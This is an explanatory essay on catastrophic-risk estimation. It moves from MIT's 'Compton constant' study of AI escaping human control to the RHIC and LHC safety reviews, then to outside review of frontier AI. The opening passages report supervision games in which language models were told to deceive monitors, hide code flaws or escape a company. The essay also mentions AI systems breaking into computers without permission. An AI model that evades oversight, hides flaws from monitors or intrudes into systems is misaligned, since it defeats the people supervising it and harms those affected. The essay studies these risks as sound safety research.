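In April 2025, Engels and colleagues at MIT, including the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed that researchers estimate a similar number for superintelligence. They call it the Compton constant, the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The following month Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies had to calculate a percentage, because it wasn't enough to "feel good about it". His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

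The MIT group began by studying how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get something past the other, such as a hidden flaw in a computer program. They then modeled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next.

With a gap in general ability at which the stronger player would normally win about ten games out of eleven, the best chain of supervision succeeded 9.4% of the time in a game about an AI trying to escape from a company, 10.0% in the game with hidden flaws, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate before a judge. The debate result is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

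These percentages measure performance in simplified games, where the researchers told the models to deceive. They don't estimate the chance that a real system will try to escape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the work in more realistic settings. Their paper offers a method for estimating the Compton constant but no value for it.

They also point out that a single probability isn't enough if companies keep replacing their systems with stronger ones. If each replacement carries a 10% chance of permanent loss of control and companies make one a year, the chance of still being in control falls to half in about six and a half years. At 1% per replacement, that takes 69 years with yearly replacements but only about six with monthly ones. Physicists could estimate the risk of atmospheric ignition once and expect the answer to hold for every similar bomb, but an AI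 risk estimate would have to be updated for each new system and its safeguards.

Published estimates of the Compton constant also vary much more than the physicists' views did. The MIT group lists Geoffrey Hinton among those who expect loss of control by default, and puts Dario Amodei's estimate at 10% to 20% and that of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, at close to zero. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times the limit that Buck reported. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the lack of agreement as a reason to develop better methods, and cites the MIT work as an example.

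Some earlier work on controlling AI gives reasons to doubt that a useful estimate of the risk is possible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues from the mathematics of computing that no general method can predict what every program will do. People run ordinary programs safely without such a method, but it is unclear, according to the paper, whether they could do the same with superintelligence. This rules out a perfect test, but not an estimate with a wide margin of error. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests that a precise probability may matter less than work on the control problem. That is a reasonable argument against spending years refining a number, but a government deciding whether to go ahead still needs some estimate to compare with its cutoff.

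James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, disputes the premise, calling superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He notes that the loudest warnings often come from the people building it. If he is right, a company's calculation could make the company's own forecast look scientific.

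Manhattan Project scientists could calculate an upper limit on how fast nitrogen in the air would react, so their conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite could hold even if they were badly wrong about the details. Nobody has found a comparable limit on what an AI system more capable than its supervisors could do. An AI company could still publish the evidence behind its risk estimate and let outsiders check it, which secrecy prevented before the Trinity test.

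## The particle collider safety reviews

Half a century after the wartime physicists judged a risk to the whole planet in secret, physicists at two particle colliders faced a similar question in public. A collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together so that scientists can study the fragments. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei at much higher energies.

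Critics feared that a collision might cause one of three disasters. It might create a strangelet, a speck of matter containing "strange" quarks, which would convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 meters in radius. It might cause vacuum decay, a shift of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a microscopic black hole that slowly consumed the planet.

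### The Brookhaven review

The concern about RHIC began with a July 1999 letter to *Scientific American* from a reader who asked whether the machine could make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned strangelets as a respectable theoretical possibility, though he called a strangelet disaster implausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries after his reply. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished by the end of September.

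*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. A strangelet disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough to do damage, gold collisions to produce them, and the strangelets to be negatively charged. Positively charged ones would repel nuclei and do no harm. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions unlikely, and excluded a disaster on those grounds alone.

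They also pointed to evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei that strike the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them. Over about five billion years, iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar surface roughly 10^28 times at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should already have become a strangelet.

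The comparison has a gap. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be left almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break apart before it stopped. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made there would drift into a gas cloud and end up inside a new star, which it would destroy in an explosion like a supernova. Supernovae are too rare to leave room for many such explosions, so at most one RHIC collision in 10^19 could make a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk is at most

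20 billion × 1/10^19 = 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years

Jaffe and colleagues noted a loophole in this bound too, since a strangelet could decay before it reached a star but still live long enough to destroy the Earth if a laboratory produced it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more loopholes but said they did not affect the theoretical case for safety. The physicists answered that critics can defeat any bound if they may assume arbitrarily bad physics. This reply is reasonable because each loophole requires strangelets to have another special property besides the four they already need.

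*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a less obvious problem with relying on Earth's survival as evidence of safety, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to ask about the risk would live on a planet that had survived, and would see much the same evidence as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using estimates of when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the mistake strengthened the case for safety.

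### 120 expected deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the ten-year bound by the number of people alive:

2/100,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. People usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, so a tiny chance of killing everyone, with an average toll of 120 deaths, should be at least as unacceptable. The claim about 500 million years was also wrong, because the upper bounds on the yearly risk add up to roughly one over that time, which allows a high chance of destroying the Earth.

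Jaffe and colleagues made a worse mistake. The first version of their review gave three bounds from the Moon's survival, based on different assumptions. The weakest put the chance of disaster below about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and they wrote that it still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how this had happened. If a disaster at RHIC had been nearly certain, the Moon would have been exposed to about 10,000 dangerous strangelets and could hardly have survived. But if the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to about one on average, with a 37% chance of none, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that small.

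After Kent's criticism, they revised the weakest bound to 1 in 100,000, which implies up to 60,000 expected deaths, and dropped the reassuring phrase. They also said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort to obtain approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

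Kent took his standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which limited the yearly chance of some accidents to one in a million even if they would kill only about five people. For the same expected deaths, the limit on extinction risk would be about one in 10^15 per year. Dar and colleagues' bound is about two million times higher. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter. Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent put the asteroid risk at about one in a billion per year, but replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

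Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN authors, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". A better reply is that 120 was an upper limit, not an estimate. Kent agreed that the real risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was right. But the bounds were supposed to reassure people who didn't want to rely on theory, and Kent had shown that the astronomical evidence alone was too weak to do that.

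### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Kent left out the benefits of the experiment. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, included them in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He put RHIC's cost at $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and assumed benefits of $250 million a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 3%, that comes to a net gain of about $400 million. He then assumed a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction and valued the loss at $600 trillion. The expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade, turned the gain into a net loss of about $100 million. He concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

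The result depends on figures nobody knew. Posner's yearly risk was fifty times the bound of Dar and colleagues, and with their figure RHIC easily passes the cost-benefit test. But Posner's $600 trillion value for human extinction is only $100,000 per person, a hundredth of the usual American value of a statistical life. The next table gives new calculations that treat Dar and colleagues' bound as the real risk and keep Posner's other assumptions.

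| Whose deaths count | Value per life | Expected loss over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $10 million | $48 million | Gain of about $370 million |
| Everyone | $10 million | $1 billion | Loss of about $600 million |
| Everyone | $2.7 million (the OECD's world average) | $280 million | Gain of about $140 million |

A government that counted only its own citizens would therefore run the collider, while a planner might refuse, depending on the value it placed on life. The gap would shrink if the table also included what foreigners gain from the physics results, which scientists publish for everyone.

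### Black holes at CERN

The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) how the argument about black holes had changed several times by 2008. The Brookhaven panel had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 physicists showed that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra hidden dimensions. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect most physicists accept but nobody has observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had supported the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation. He told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for them not to evaporate, but CERN now wanted an argument that would hold even if they didn't.

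*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined whether black holes made at the LHC could endanger the Earth if they didn't evaporate. Those with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years without harm. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while some made at the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano doubted that black holes could be both stable and neutral, but calculated what would happen if they were. In some versions of the theory, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. In the fastest case, it might take as little as 300,000 years.

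For these faster cases, they turned to white dwarfs, burned-out stars dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. If colliders could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs too, destroying the stars long ago. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. According to *The Black Hole Case*, this part of the argument relied on eight stars with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

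CERN's Safety Assessment Group relied on this work for its own report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The group calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, "and the planet still exists". Several pages later, the group explains that the Earth's survival proves little about neutral black holes.

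The strangelet risk also needed a new assessment for the LHC. By Dar and colleagues' formula, the safety margin there was about 53,000 times smaller than at RHIC, which raises the limit on the annual risk from 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000. Dar and colleagues had advised finding better limits. Ellis and colleagues used measurements from RHIC, where the collisions had behaved like a furnace at more than a trillion degrees. They compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace, and expected the LHC to produce even fewer strangelets.

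### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Mangano, in a talk at Oxford cited in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40. Ord and colleagues object that a figure like this is only the chance of disaster if the argument is correct. The full chance is

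P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

As with the wartime ignition calculations, the risk from a flawed argument can be much larger than the risk the argument estimates. Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they checked them all as closely as the top journals do. They also count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

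For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, which allows a total risk of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to study it before CERN went ahead.

The physicists' best answer is that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster likely. For a stable, neutral black hole to threaten the Earth, several well-tested principles of physics would also have to be wrong. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million rather than 0.15%, the expected toll at the LHC is less than one death. Ord and colleagues also praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, so that if one fails another still applies. But nobody has a reliable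 way to estimate the chance of disaster given an unknown mistake, so the dispute is about how much to trust well-tested physics. No human argument can provide anywhere near the certainty that a probability of one in 10^40 implies.

RHIC and the LHC have since run for many years without harm, and the LHC has found no microscopic black holes. That rules out quick disasters, such as the one Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, thought might happen roughly five years after full-energy collisions began. It doesn't rule out a disaster that takes 300,000 years, and the white dwarfs are still the main evidence against that.

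### Three courts

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They argued that US agencies helping to pay for it should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, was too small to make the LHC a major federal action. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because their fear was speculative and because the US government didn't control CERN, so its failure to prepare the statement could not have caused the harm they feared.

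A German citizen living in Zurich asked Germany's constitutional court to make her government act against the experiments. The court rejected the complaint in February 2010 because she hadn't given a coherent account of how the harm could happen. It held that general distrust of established physics wasn't enough, and that she had to show a conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster, however great the feared damage.

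Rössler and other critics applied to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008, relying on the right to life. The court refused an emergency order almost immediately and published no reasons. Because the human rights convention binds governments, the critics could not bring a case against CERN, an international organization, and had to argue that its member states had failed to protect them.

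None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe. The German court's rule is sensible, because without it anyone could stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. But under this rule outsiders need a physicist's expertise to get a hearing, and nearly all the experts work in the field under review.

### Who could say no

The laboratories chose their own reviewers. Brookhaven's director picked the RHIC panel, and De Rújula's team worked at CERN, which was planning similar experiments. CERN's 2003 panel had six members, one of them from its own staff. Its 2008 group came almost entirely from CERN's theory division, and one member, Mangano, was an author of the paper the group relied on. Mangano had said that most of CERN's member governments were waiting for a chance to shut it down, so its physicists had a strong motive to calm the public. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist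 who studied the RHIC reports, thought that many colleagues worried more about public relations than complete objectivity.

Changes in the safety arguments don't prove bias. Physicists themselves published the theories that undermined earlier reassurances, and CERN commissioned new work in response. The mistake was to present each argument as conclusive before anyone had tested it.

The reviews' best feature was that anyone could read the calculations, which is how Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found the errors. But the timing was poor, because CERN released the Giddings and Mangano paper only a few months before the LHC started, after its safety group had used it to write a report. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand and bring in experts with no stake in the result. Ord and colleagues suggested having one team estimate the risk and another attack the estimate. *Possibility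 of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) was better timed. It repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful, long before anyone could build it.

Governments could have stopped the LHC, just as Congress had canceled a larger American collider in 1993, mainly over its cost. But no outside regulator was responsible for approving the LHC's safety, and CERN's 20 member states made the decision. People in Africa or most of Asia had no vote, although a disaster would have killed them too.

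### Outside review of frontier AI

Reviews of frontier AI in late 2026 share several of these weaknesses. Companies write their own risk reports and choose most of the outsiders who see their models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Six American companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

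An embedded evaluator could see more than Kent, who had only published papers to work from. The collider reviews suggest that evaluators need to be free to publish what they find, and that someone outside the company must be able to act on it. An auditor who can only advise has no more power over a release than Calogero had over RHIC. The arrangements are also more national than CERN's, because the accord is between one government and its companies, while the risk falls on every country.

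AI companies also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record. Cosmic rays reach energies above those of any existing collider, so physicists could look at what had already happened in nature under more extreme conditions. There is no such natural test of an AI system more capable than the people supervising it. A company can't settle the question by citing earlier models that did no serious harm, just as Brookhaven couldn't rely on earlier, weaker accelerators, because the concern was about what might first happen at higher energies.

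Ord and colleagues note that an estimate of a catastrophic risk can be checked if it also predicts smaller, more common accidents. Colliders had no small strangelet accidents to count, but AI systems have already broken into computers without permission, and a company should be able to use its risk model to predict how often that will happen. If those predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the model's estimate for larger incidents.

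Both the claimed risks and the proposed limits are also much higher for AI than for colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the objection that worrying about tiny probabilities of enormous disasters would forbid almost everything by noting that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". It also argues that regulators often have to use rough and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Jones's cutoff of 4.9% is about 300,000 times the illustrative limit that Ord and colleagues used for the LHC, mainly because Jones assumes a fivefold rise in growth, while a collider mostly produces knowledge. An AI company therefore wouldn't need an argument as strong as CERN's to meet Jones's cutoff, but it would still have to show that a risk many researchers put at 10% is below 4.9%.
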